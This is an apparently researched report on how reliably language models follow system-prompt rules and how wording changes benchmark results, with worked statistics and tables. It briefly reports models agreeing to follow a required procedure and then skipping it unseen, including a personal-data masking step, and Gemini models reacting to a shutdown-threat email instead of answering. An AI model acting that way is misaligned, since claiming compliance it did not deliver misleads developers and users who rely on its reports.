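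So failures may be close to independent when a particular model makes a real attempt at the task, but multiplying average pass rates predicts combined results poorly. In Xu and colleagues' tests of format rules, the average pass rate for a single rule was at most 40.1%, which would imply at most 6.4% for three rules together, but the actual rate was 12.5%.

The product is still a rough guide to how reliably a model must follow each rule. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time and the failures are independent, about 60% of replies will follow all ten. Raising that to 90% would require the model to follow each rule 99% of the time.

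### What planning, correction and retries recover

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan before writing did not consistently help, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse. Asking the model to check and revise its own reply raised the share of fully correct replies by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7.

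Drawing five replies and counting a success if any of them kept every rule helped more, raising the success rate by up to 22 to 24 points. The gain would have been 51 to 54 points if the replies had failed independently, but a model tended to fail the same prompt repeatedly, even though the five texts differed. Correction and retries each let a model cope with only one or two more rules. Retrying also requires a program that can recognise the successful reply, and no such program exists for a rule like "be tactful".

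Letting the model reason seems to help. Xu and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's success rate on format rules from 22.3% to 37.6%, although replies grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. A request to plan may add little for models that already reason by default.

### Nested formats and rules for one section

Some rules apply only to part of a reply, such as a word limit on one field of a JSON object. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested how well models follow such rules in July 2026, using 600 prompts. At depth 0, every rule applied to the whole reply. At depth 3, some rules applied to an item inside a subsection of a section. The table shows the share of replies that followed every rule.

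| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came with the first level of nesting. Deeper prompts usually also contain more rules, so the loss can't all be attributed to nesting. Nesting is common in practice. Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from popular software projects. Of those that specified a structured format, 68% had at least one level of nesting, but only 4% had three or more.

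The hardest rules to follow were exact counts. The seven models hit an exact character count in 53.5% of attempts and an exact word count in 67.3%. GPT-5.5 did so in 90% and 97%, so this weakness is fading in the strongest models.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested more recent models in October 2026 and seemed to find the opposite. The models wrote documents in which each rule applied either to one named section or to the whole text. The score is a weighted share of the rules followed, where 1 is perfect.

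| Model | Rules for named sections | Rules for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did better with rules for named sections, even though those prompts contained far more rules, up to 80. Adding rules to other sections barely affected how well they handled a given section. The small GPT-5 nano showed the opposite pattern.

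The two studies are compatible because they score replies differently. Mao and Chen count a reply as a failure if it breaks even one rule, while a score of 0.95 on a document with 80 equally weighted rules would mean about four broken rules. The sections in *LIFT* also have clear headings with their rules listed underneath, and no nested fields. This suggests stating in a system prompt which part of the reply each rule governs and keeping the structure to one level. None of these benchmarks tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the current limits are probably somewhat higher.

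### Long conversations

A system prompt has to work throughout a conversation. Xu and colleagues found no loss of compliance as conversations grew from four to ten user turns, and models followed rules from the first turn as often as rules from the last. But another model had written the earlier replies, so the model under test never continued from its own mistakes. Camassa and Shiller's experiments with scripted replies show how much a run of earlier failures can affect compliance.

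In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) had each model write all its own replies. Across 150 conversations, a simulated user changed the subject and added, altered or dropped rules, and ended the conversation after three failed replies in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and satisfied every current rule in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 11.4 fully correct turns, and the other eight models averaged between 3.9 and 7.2. These models date from 2025, and the simulated user changed its demands more often than most customers do. Xu and colleagues also cite a benchmark called SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations, most of all when users kept adding rules. A ten-turn test with no changes of subject or rules is therefore a weak test of a product that people use for hours.

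### Instructions about how to work

Some instructions concern the model's procedure, such as opening each file separately before summarising them. The finished summary may look the same whether or not the model followed the instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared the replies of six models with logs of the tools they had used. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

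In the main result, none of 60 sessions followed the instruction to read fifty files one at a time, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so in all ten of its sessions. Shin says the default request was worded "check these files", which makes the 0% less surprising. Adding "do NOT batch read" raised compliance to 90–100% in four of the six models.

The failure on a second task is harder to explain away. The models had to scan records for personal data, mask it, and only then analyse the records. They followed this sequence in only 4% of sessions, even though they had no tool for processing records in bulk. When the task was to record a reason for each decision, which does show in the text, compliance was 97%. Nine people read only the replies, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed its instructions.

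A developer who needs the model to follow a particular procedure should check the tool log or remove the alternatives. Removing the tool that read files in bulk, for example, raised average compliance from 0% to 75%. For personal data, the safest design is to mask the records with ordinary software before the model receives them.

### System prompt or user message

Putting a rule in the system prompt does not guarantee better compliance, though it is the natural place for rules that apply to every conversation. Mu and colleagues took a standard test that puts the rules and the task together in the user's message, and moved the rules to the system prompt. Models that followed the rules well in the user's message did not always do so when the rules were in the system prompt. In Shin's experiments, the position of an instruction explained 8.9% of the variation in compliance and its wording 35.8%.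 The order of the rules within a prompt made almost no difference in Vasileva's tests.

Position matters more when the system prompt and the user disagree. In one test by Mu and colleagues, the system prompt restricts an assistant to writing sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined and explained what it could help with, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that models differ widely in such conflicts, so developers have to test which instruction takes priority on the model they intend to use. They can also prevent some conflicts by saying in the system prompt what users may change. For example, the prompt can set a default language but let the model switch to the user's own.

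Rules within one prompt can also contradict each other. Vasileva included 444 impossible tasks to see which rule the models would drop. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers written in digits, the models kept the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. When one rule banned a letter and another required a word containing it, they included the word 73% of the time and never kept the ban. A contradiction can disable the same rule in every reply, and the developer may not notice if that rule seldom matters.

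### Length, prohibitions and examples

In 2026, developers' advice shifted toward shorter system prompts. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, July 2026) is an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Anthropic's coding tool. They had cut its system prompt by 80% for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 but kept the full version for older models. Willison also quotes OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.6, which recommends removing repeated instructions and examples. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%.

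This fits the evidence that every added rule has a downside. But both companies were testing coding agents, and because they changed several things at once, their results don't show how much of the effect came from fewer rules, fewer examples or less repetition.

Shihipar also advises against long lists of prohibitions, especially ones that may conflict with a user's later request, and prefers to give the model more context. In Willison's summary, such lists can lower the quality of results from the latest models. The measured results don't justify avoiding every "do not". Avoiding a forbidden word was among the easiest rules to follow in Vasileva's tests, and "do NOT batch read" worked for most of Shin's models. It failed completely with GPT-4o, whose compliance rose to 62% when the request instead began "as a senior auditor". In Rana's experiments, however, naming a forbidden word sometimes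 made a small model more likely to use it. None of these studies isolated the effect of rewording a rule from negative to positive, so the choice between "don't use jargon" and "use plain words" remains a matter of judgement. A narrow prohibition seems safe, but a broad one, such as "never discuss money", is more likely to conflict with a reasonable request.

Wu tests whether each instruction is true in every case, because the model receives it in every case. The Claude Code prompt used to require the model to verify all changes to a user interface. That makes little sense for a one-word correction when the user has asked for a quick fix, so the team rewrote the rule to explain when running the app is worthwhile. The new rule relies on the model's judgement, which is one reason older models still have the longer prompt.

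Shihipar says that models from around the time of Opus 4 needed many examples, but that newer models produced more creative work without them. The older results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with both observations, since examples made Mistral 7B a better classifier but also biased Llama 2's first tokens. For a current large model, it makes sense to start without examples and add them only if a description alone doesn't produce the right replies. Smaller models may still need examples, preferably with varied answers.

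### One system prompt rewritten

The following system prompt is invented, for an assistant that answers customers of an online furniture shop. It contains about fifteen rules.

> You are a friendly assistant for Marlow Furniture. ALWAYS be polite. NEVER be rude. Do not use jargon. Do not use emojis. Every reply must have exactly 60 words in exactly 3 sentences. Always apologise. Always look up the order first and check each item in it separately. Never discuss refunds. If a customer asks for a refund, explain our 30-day policy. Reply in JSON with the keys "message" and "actions", where "actions" is a list and each item has a "reason" of exactly 10 words. Example: if the customer asks "Where is my table?", write "We are so sorry! Your table is on its way." Remember, NEVER be rude.

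The example breaks the rules on word count, sentence count and JSON. A shorter version could read:

> You answer questions from customers of Marlow Furniture, an online shop. Many of them are waiting for a delivery or have received something damaged. Write in plain, friendly English. Two or three sentences are usually enough, but write more if the customer needs steps to follow. If the question is about an order, base your answer on the order record supplied with it. Customers can return any item for a refund within 30 days. If someone asks for a refund, explain this and set "refund_request" to true. The refunds team will make the decision.

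| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact counts become a usual length | Exact word counts were among the hardest rules for Mao and Chen's models |
| The nested "actions" list becomes one true-or-false field | Success fell most sharply at the first level of nesting |
| Software looks up the order and every item in it | Shin's models often skipped steps that left no trace in the reply |
| The ban on discussing refunds goes | It contradicted the next rule, and Vasileva's models regularly dropped one of two conflicting rules |
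| "Always apologise" becomes a description of the customers | Wu's test: an apology is wrong when nothing has gone wrong |
| The repeated rule and the example go | OpenAI's guide and the Claude Code team both recommend this for recent models |

The software should also enforce the two JSON fields, "message" and "refund_request", so the prompt no longer has to describe the format in full. That leaves about five rules. If the model followed each rule 98% of the time and failures were independent, about 74% of replies would satisfy all fifteen original rules, compared with about 90% for the remaining five.

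Dropping the bans on jargon and emojis is the change with the weakest support. If emojis appear in trial replies, the developer should restore "do not use emojis", since models tend to follow such a narrow prohibition. On a small or older model, the developer should also try the new prompt with two or three added examples that follow all its rules.

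## Measuring how far a change of wording moves the result

When someone shortens a system prompt or rewords a survey question, the answers can change because of the new wording or because of sampling noise. Comparing the old and new versions once can't separate the two effects. The usual procedure is to write several variants, check that they mean the same thing, run each one several times, and compare the differences between variants with the differences between repeats.

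### Writing the variants and checking them

A model can write variants quickly, but a person should read them. "Ought cities to ban private cars from their centres?" is a fair variant of the car question, but "May cities ban private cars from their centres?" is not. Like Himmelreich's "morally permissible" version, it is about what is allowed instead of what is advisable. Two wordings are different questions if a sensible person could answer Yes to one and No to the other.

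Software that compares the similarity of two texts is a poor way to check that a rewording keeps the original meaning. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used such software to replace medical terms with synonyms. It correctly replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", but another of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can also miss a negation, which reverses the meaning of a sentence but leaves most of its words unchanged.

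Variants written with more care can also be faulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark of simple tasks, began as 315 groups of related prompts. The researchers kept the 251 whose original question most human testers could solve, then audited those and removed another 115 for reasons including ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. Without the audit, many of these faults would have been mistaken for unreliability in the models.

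### Subtracting the sampling noise

The simplest check for noise is to run the original prompt twice. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, did this with thirty papers. The minor flaws found in two runs of the original prompts had an overlap score of 0.683. The score was 0.751 between the original and a paraphrase, and 0.680 between the original and a version without examples. Rewording the prompts therefore changed the list of minor flaws no more than rerunning them did.

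For Yes/No answers, a researcher can subtract the noise directly. If each variant gets n replies and the average share of Yes is p, then

variance due to wording ≈ observed variance between variants − p(1 − p)/n

Suppose ten variants of the car question get 50 replies each, and the share of Yes averages 60% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between variants. The observed variance is 0.0144, and sampling alone would produce about 0.0048. Subtracting the two leaves a variance of 0.0096 as the effect of wording, which is a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the subtraction gives a number below zero, the data show no effect beyond noise.

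Across many questions, wording can affect scores in two ways. It can raise or lower the score on all the questions, or it can interact with them, helping on some and hurting on others. If wording A scores 90% on one question and 30% on another, and wording B does the reverse, both average 60%, so comparing the averages shows no difference. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that tested four models, attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to this interaction. The share exceeded 70% on two of the language tests. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

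### Spread, rankings and pass^k

Many papers report the best-to-worst spread, the highest score from any variant minus the lowest. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the number of variants and replies. In the car example, even if wording had no effect, the best and worst of ten variants would differ by about 21 points on average, because each has only 50 replies. With thirty variants, the expected gap would be about 28 points. A spread therefore means little unless the paper also gives the number of variants and the amount of noise.

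People who compare models care more about whether the ranking changes. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1. If two neighbours swap places, ρ falls to 0.8 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven, so correlations from studies with different numbers of models aren't directly comparable.

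For software that has to work every time, the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n runs. With five successes in six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and 5 of them avoid the failure. So the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, although the success rate for one run is 83%.

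| Successes in six runs | One run | All four runs (pass^4) | All four runs of four such variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% | 0.002% |

The last column multiplies the pass^4 of four variants that each had the same number of successes. If each variant fails one of its six runs, this product falls to about 1%. The more familiar pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, would be 100% in every row.

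For an opinion question, which has no correct answer, a researcher can calculate the probability that k replies agree. If 75% of replies to the car question are Yes and the rest are No, four replies will all agree only about 32% of the time.

### From FormatSpread to single characters

Interest in the problem grew with two 2024 papers, which Sadrieh summarises. Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that changes only superficial features of a prompt, such as separators, capitalisation and spacing. They found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, evaluating more than 6.5 million instances, and found that the choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

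Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only one character of the prompt. Multiple-choice tests often show the model a few solved questions before the real one. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators between the questions, including a line break, a comma and a question mark. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread |
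|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 33.0% | 45.6 |

GPT-4o has the largest spread, mostly because of two separators. The question mark gave 33% and the colon 49%, while 27 of the other 28 separators gave between 65% and 79%. Without the question mark and colon, the spread would be under 18 points. The spread also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models had spreads of 2 to 10 points.

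When Su and colleagues gave the three smaller models the same separator, Qwen came first on MMLU with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B could lead only if its competitors had a different separator from its own. The paper's claim that the right separator can put any model in the lead is therefore stronger than its MMLU results support.

They recommend the line break and the exclamation mark, which worked well for the open models, but GPT-4o scored below average with both. They also tried naming the separator at the start of the prompt, which raised average scores. They describe this as an improvement in robustness, but it didn't always narrow the spread between separators. On a test of common sense, the average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 58%, while the gap between its best and worst separators grew from 29 points to 46.

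### Is rigid scoring to blame?

Some of these large effects may come from the scoring program. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact* that much of the reported sensitivity arises because programs fail to recognise correct answers in an unexpected form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities a model gave to the options, without reading a written reply. Hua and colleagues then had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each written reply with the correct answer.

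On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the twelve templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. Rankings also became more stable:

| Rank correlation between templates | Four open models, probabilities | Same four models, judge | All seven models, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

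The first two columns of figures give the fair comparison. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the four open models still often changed rank when the judge scored their answers. Adding three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because those models were clearly better than the rest and easy to rank under any wording.

A conventional scoring program doesn't necessarily make results unstable. On a mathematics benchmark, the program could recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

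This criticism applies to the single-character study, which also used option probabilities for its open models. Gemma 2 9B scored 90% on ARC-Challenge in Hua and colleagues' tests with the judge, but between 59% and 70% in Su and colleagues' tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83% and 42% to 48%. The prompts also differed, but gaps this large suggest that the probability method missed much of what the models could do. Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that first tokens are more sensitive to the prompt than written answers is consistent with this. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because its API gave no access to probabilities and the researchers had to score its written replies. They found that the standard text-matching program misread the replies and used a different one, but the 33% score could still partly reflect the form of the replies.

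Alkaeed's healthcare study, from June 2026, has a related weakness. It gave older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, medical exam questions with changed words or a changed sentence structure. The share of valid replies that followed the instructions fell from 97–99% with the original prompts to 90–95% with restructured ones. The main results measure how similar the text is to a reference answer, the share of valid replies and compliance with instructions. They don't show how often the medical advice became wrong, although the abstract warns of changed diagnoses and dangerous advice. With 100 questions per condition, a drop of four or five points in one model could be noise, although all five models declined.

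A model used as a judge is also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses, using two equivalent grading prompts. With 20 trials per prompt, the preferred response was the same under both prompts for eight of ten questions with GPT-4o mini and seven with GPT-4.1 mini. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a known solution. Hua and colleagues' scores on ARC-Challenge barely changed when they replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o mini.

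The strongest evidence against treating sensitivity as mainly a scoring error comes from Hua and colleagues' own human evaluation. Annotators checked the answers produced with all twelve templates for 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as minimal variation, which is reasonable for a benchmark's average score but not for somebody who needs the answer to one question.

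Both readings can be true because changes on individual questions cancel out in the average. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, 270 answers are right or wrong at random depending on the template, and the rest never change. The standard deviation of the total score would be about 0.8 percentage points. Better scoring also wouldn't eliminate cases such as Himmelreich's trolley variants, where GPT-4o's written verdicts changed.

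### Large swings on single questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School measured this cancellation directly in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per wording at temperature 0. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

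When the prompt said "Please", GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often than with the other wording, and another 63 points less often. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because with 100 runs per wording the largest chance difference among 198 questions would be about 20 points. Yet the overall results were nearly the same for both wordings. The share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly in most runs differed by 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and the share it answered correctly in all 100 runs was identical.

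In the same report, removing an instruction to write the answer in a set format also lowered the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs, by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly in most runs changed by only 1.5 points. So the instruction seems to have made correct answers more consistent without making the models better at the questions. Part of the gain could also come from replies that were easier for the scoring program to read.

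A later report in the series, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), tested threats and offers of money on five models. The prompts included a promise of a trillion dollars for a correct answer and a threat to kick a puppy. Overall effects were small. Scores on individual questions changed by up to 36 points in one direction and 35 in the other, but this is weaker evidence than in the first report because each wording had only 25 runs per question. With so few runs, the largest of 198 differences could be more than 30 points by chance. The clearest effect occurred when the prompt contained an email threatening to shut the model down. Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

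The fourth report assigned the model a role, such as a physics expert or a toddler. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, expert roles gave no consistent improvement across six models, and the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of them. Assigning a role arguably changes the task, so lower accuracy in the toddler role is hardly a failure. Models given the wrong speciality sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

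A company choosing a model can largely ignore differences caused by wording if they cancel out across hundreds of questions, but a researcher who asks one moral question or a developer whose software makes one important decision can't, because there are no other answers to average.

### What current models still get wrong

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, covers the leading models of that month. It has 136 groups of prompts, each with an original and three variants, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or reordering a string of letters. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a model would answer correctly all sixteen times if given each of a group's four prompts four times.

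| Model | One run | Four runs of one prompt | Four runs of all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models succeed in 96% to 98% of single runs but average 85.8% on the strictest measure. If every run had an independent 97% chance of success, all sixteen runs would succeed only 61% of the time. The models do much better than that because their failures are concentrated in a few prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra shows this most clearly, as its score barely drops when it must answer the same prompt correctly four times. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in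 all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

These figures measure more than sensitivity to wording. The variants keep the type of task and its difficulty, but they can rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture, and the correct answer may also change. A model that counts four mugs correctly in one picture and miscounts five in another has made a mistake about the picture. In 83 of the 122 groups that at least two models failed, one prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. On one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This suggests that some variants were harder, since a quirk of wording would be more likely to affect different models on different variants.

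Kelly and colleagues also filtered the prompts for difficulty, keeping a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. The failure rates are therefore higher than they would be for a random selection of easy tasks. Still, 16 of the 18 models in the final tests were released after prompt collection ended.

More than half of the groups include images, which cause most of the errors. On groups with only text, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. Less reasoning lowered reliability for some models. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra still answered 94.9% of single runs correctly, but its score on the strictest measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A developer who reduces reasoning to save money should repeat the reliability test, because the single-run score can fail to show most of the loss.

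### When rewording makes no clear difference

Some checks show no consistent effect. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that keep notes about a user from earlier conversations. One failure is bringing an irrelevant note into a reply, such as mentioning a user's schooling in an answer about their health. To check whether the results depended on the system prompt, they repeated part of the test with three general-purpose prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The table shows how often irrelevant notes affected the replies, based on 50 samples.

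| Model | ChatGPT-style prompt | Gemini-style prompt | Claude-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | 52% | 62% |
| Average | 48% | 45% | 49% |

No prompt was consistently better, and the order of the models hardly changed. Individual figures moved by up to 12 points. With so few samples, that could be noise, but the check could also miss a real difference of 10 points in one model. The researchers ran the same check on a second failure, in which models agree too readily with the user's recorded beliefs. Three of the five models failed this way in 96–100% of samples under every prompt, so a change of wording could hardly raise their failure rates.

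Rewording the users' questions had similarly modest effects. The rate of irrelevant notes rose from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and fell from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. System prompts that told the models when to use the notes did change the failure rates, especially for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user would hope for this pattern, since behaviour should depend on what an instruction means rather than how it is phrased. The null result covers three prompts and one kind of task, so it supports the benchmark's main findings but does not show that system prompts in general are interchangeable.

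### Training models to ignore the wording

Developers can also try to make the model less sensitive by training it on many phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that this raised average accuracy more than the other methods tested, but did not reliably make answers to individual examples more consistent.

Sadrieh's explanation is that the phrasings interfere with one another during training. Standard training calculates a gradient for each phrasing, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to every parameter, and then averages these gradients. For 57% of parameters, the gradients for at least two phrasings had opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the changes.

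The thesis adapts two methods developed for combining separately trained models. The first, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes, finds the direction most of the remaining changes share, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three phrasings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1 to a parameter, all large enough to keep. The ordinary average is about 1.3, but Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and averages the other two, which gives 2.5. The second method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then applies the same rule about direction.

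In models where training could adjust all the parameters, the two methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy. This is useful but leaves much of the sensitivity in place, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 30%. Typical swings of 20 points would shrink to about 14.

Two other approaches did worse. One penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between phrasings, and the other pushes the internal representations of equivalent prompts together. Neither reliably reduced the variance on individual examples, and their benefits didn't carry over from the training tasks to new ones. The second approach's failure is a little surprising, given the evidence that models keep equivalent prompts far apart internally. Sadrieh found that this approach had aligned prompts with the same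 answer more than prompts with the same meaning.

Su and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea without success. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with randomly chosen separators, its MMLU scores varied by 2.2 points across the 30 characters. After ordinary training with line breaks, the scores varied by only 1.2 points, so there was little sensitivity left to remove.

Nobody has published a test of Prompt-TIES or Prompt-DARE on a model the size of GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, and users of those models can't retrain them. Their remedy is still to ask the question in several wordings, which works only if the wordings don't all bias the answer in the same direction.

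## Separating a model's judgement from the form of a yes/no question

Ten rewordings of the car question might all end with "Yes or No". If a model tends to answer "No" whatever the question, this tendency affects all ten versions, and averaging the answers does not remove it.

A model might answer "Yes" to "Do you approve of banning private cars from city centres? Answer Yes or No." because it favours the ban, the word "Yes", or the first option listed. Asking "Do you oppose banning private cars from city centres?" reverses the meaning of "Yes", so a model with a firm view should switch its answer. If it answers "No" both times, the form of the question affected the result, but the researcher cannot tell whether the model favoured the word "No" or the second option.

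### The lean towards "No" and towards doing nothing

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to several models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now outdated. In nine dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the common good, and the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people.

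Omission bias is easy to confuse with a bias towards the word "No". If someone asks "Should I report my employer?", answering "No" also recommends doing nothing. Rewording the question as "Should I stay silent?" separates the two, because recommending inaction now requires a "Yes". A model that answers "No" to both has recommended silence once and reporting once, so it is favouring the word "No" rather than inaction.

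The second study tested such rewordings with 474 people (490 in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*). Most of the models leaned towards "No", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. People did not lean this way. According to the earlier version, GPT-4o was an exception among the models. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

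Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. According to Dolan, the chat version had both biases, while the version with only pretraining had neither. Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither as well. This suggests that chat training causes the biases, much like the trained habits that Murray and colleagues found, although the comparison covers only one family of models. The direction of bias also varies between models, since GPT-4o-mini in Himmelreich's trolley test said "Yes" even when that meant leaving the lever alone.

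### Letters and the order of options

Questions with lettered options have similar problems. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US government's American Community Survey. They read the probabilities of the answer letters instead of collecting replies. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they had to add the system prompt "Please respond with a single letter." Without it, the five most likely tokens, which were all that OpenAI revealed, included no answer letter for most questions.

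Every model substantially favoured or avoided the letter A, and the smaller ones often chose it almost regardless of the question. When the researchers averaged over all possible orders of the answers, models with only pretraining gave each answer about the same probability, even when asked whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer "No". Answers from instruction-tuned models varied more, but GPT-4's were still closer to an even split than to the census figures on 19 of the 25 questions. These questions ask for facts about an unspecified person, so it's not very surprising that the models showed little preference among the answers once the effect of order was removed.

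Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled the letters, so that option B could come first, to separate the effect of the letter from that of its position. The letter affected the answers to more questions than the position did. They suspected that models favoured A because it is a common first word in English sentences, and when they replaced B with I, small models favoured I. Using letters such as R, S and N reduced the letter effect somewhat but increased the position effect, so researchers who choose neutral labels still need to vary the order.

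Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that an imbalance in the questions can make a model's preference for a label look like a moral value. They re-examined a study by Takemoto in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. "Case 1" was the option that spared the larger group in about 75% of the original scenarios, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour saving more lives.

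After balancing the scenarios, they tested four open models with three changes that should not matter. The table shows how often the models' choices changed.

| Model | "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Case labels swapped, scenarios stay in place | Scenarios swapped, labels stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% |
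| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% |

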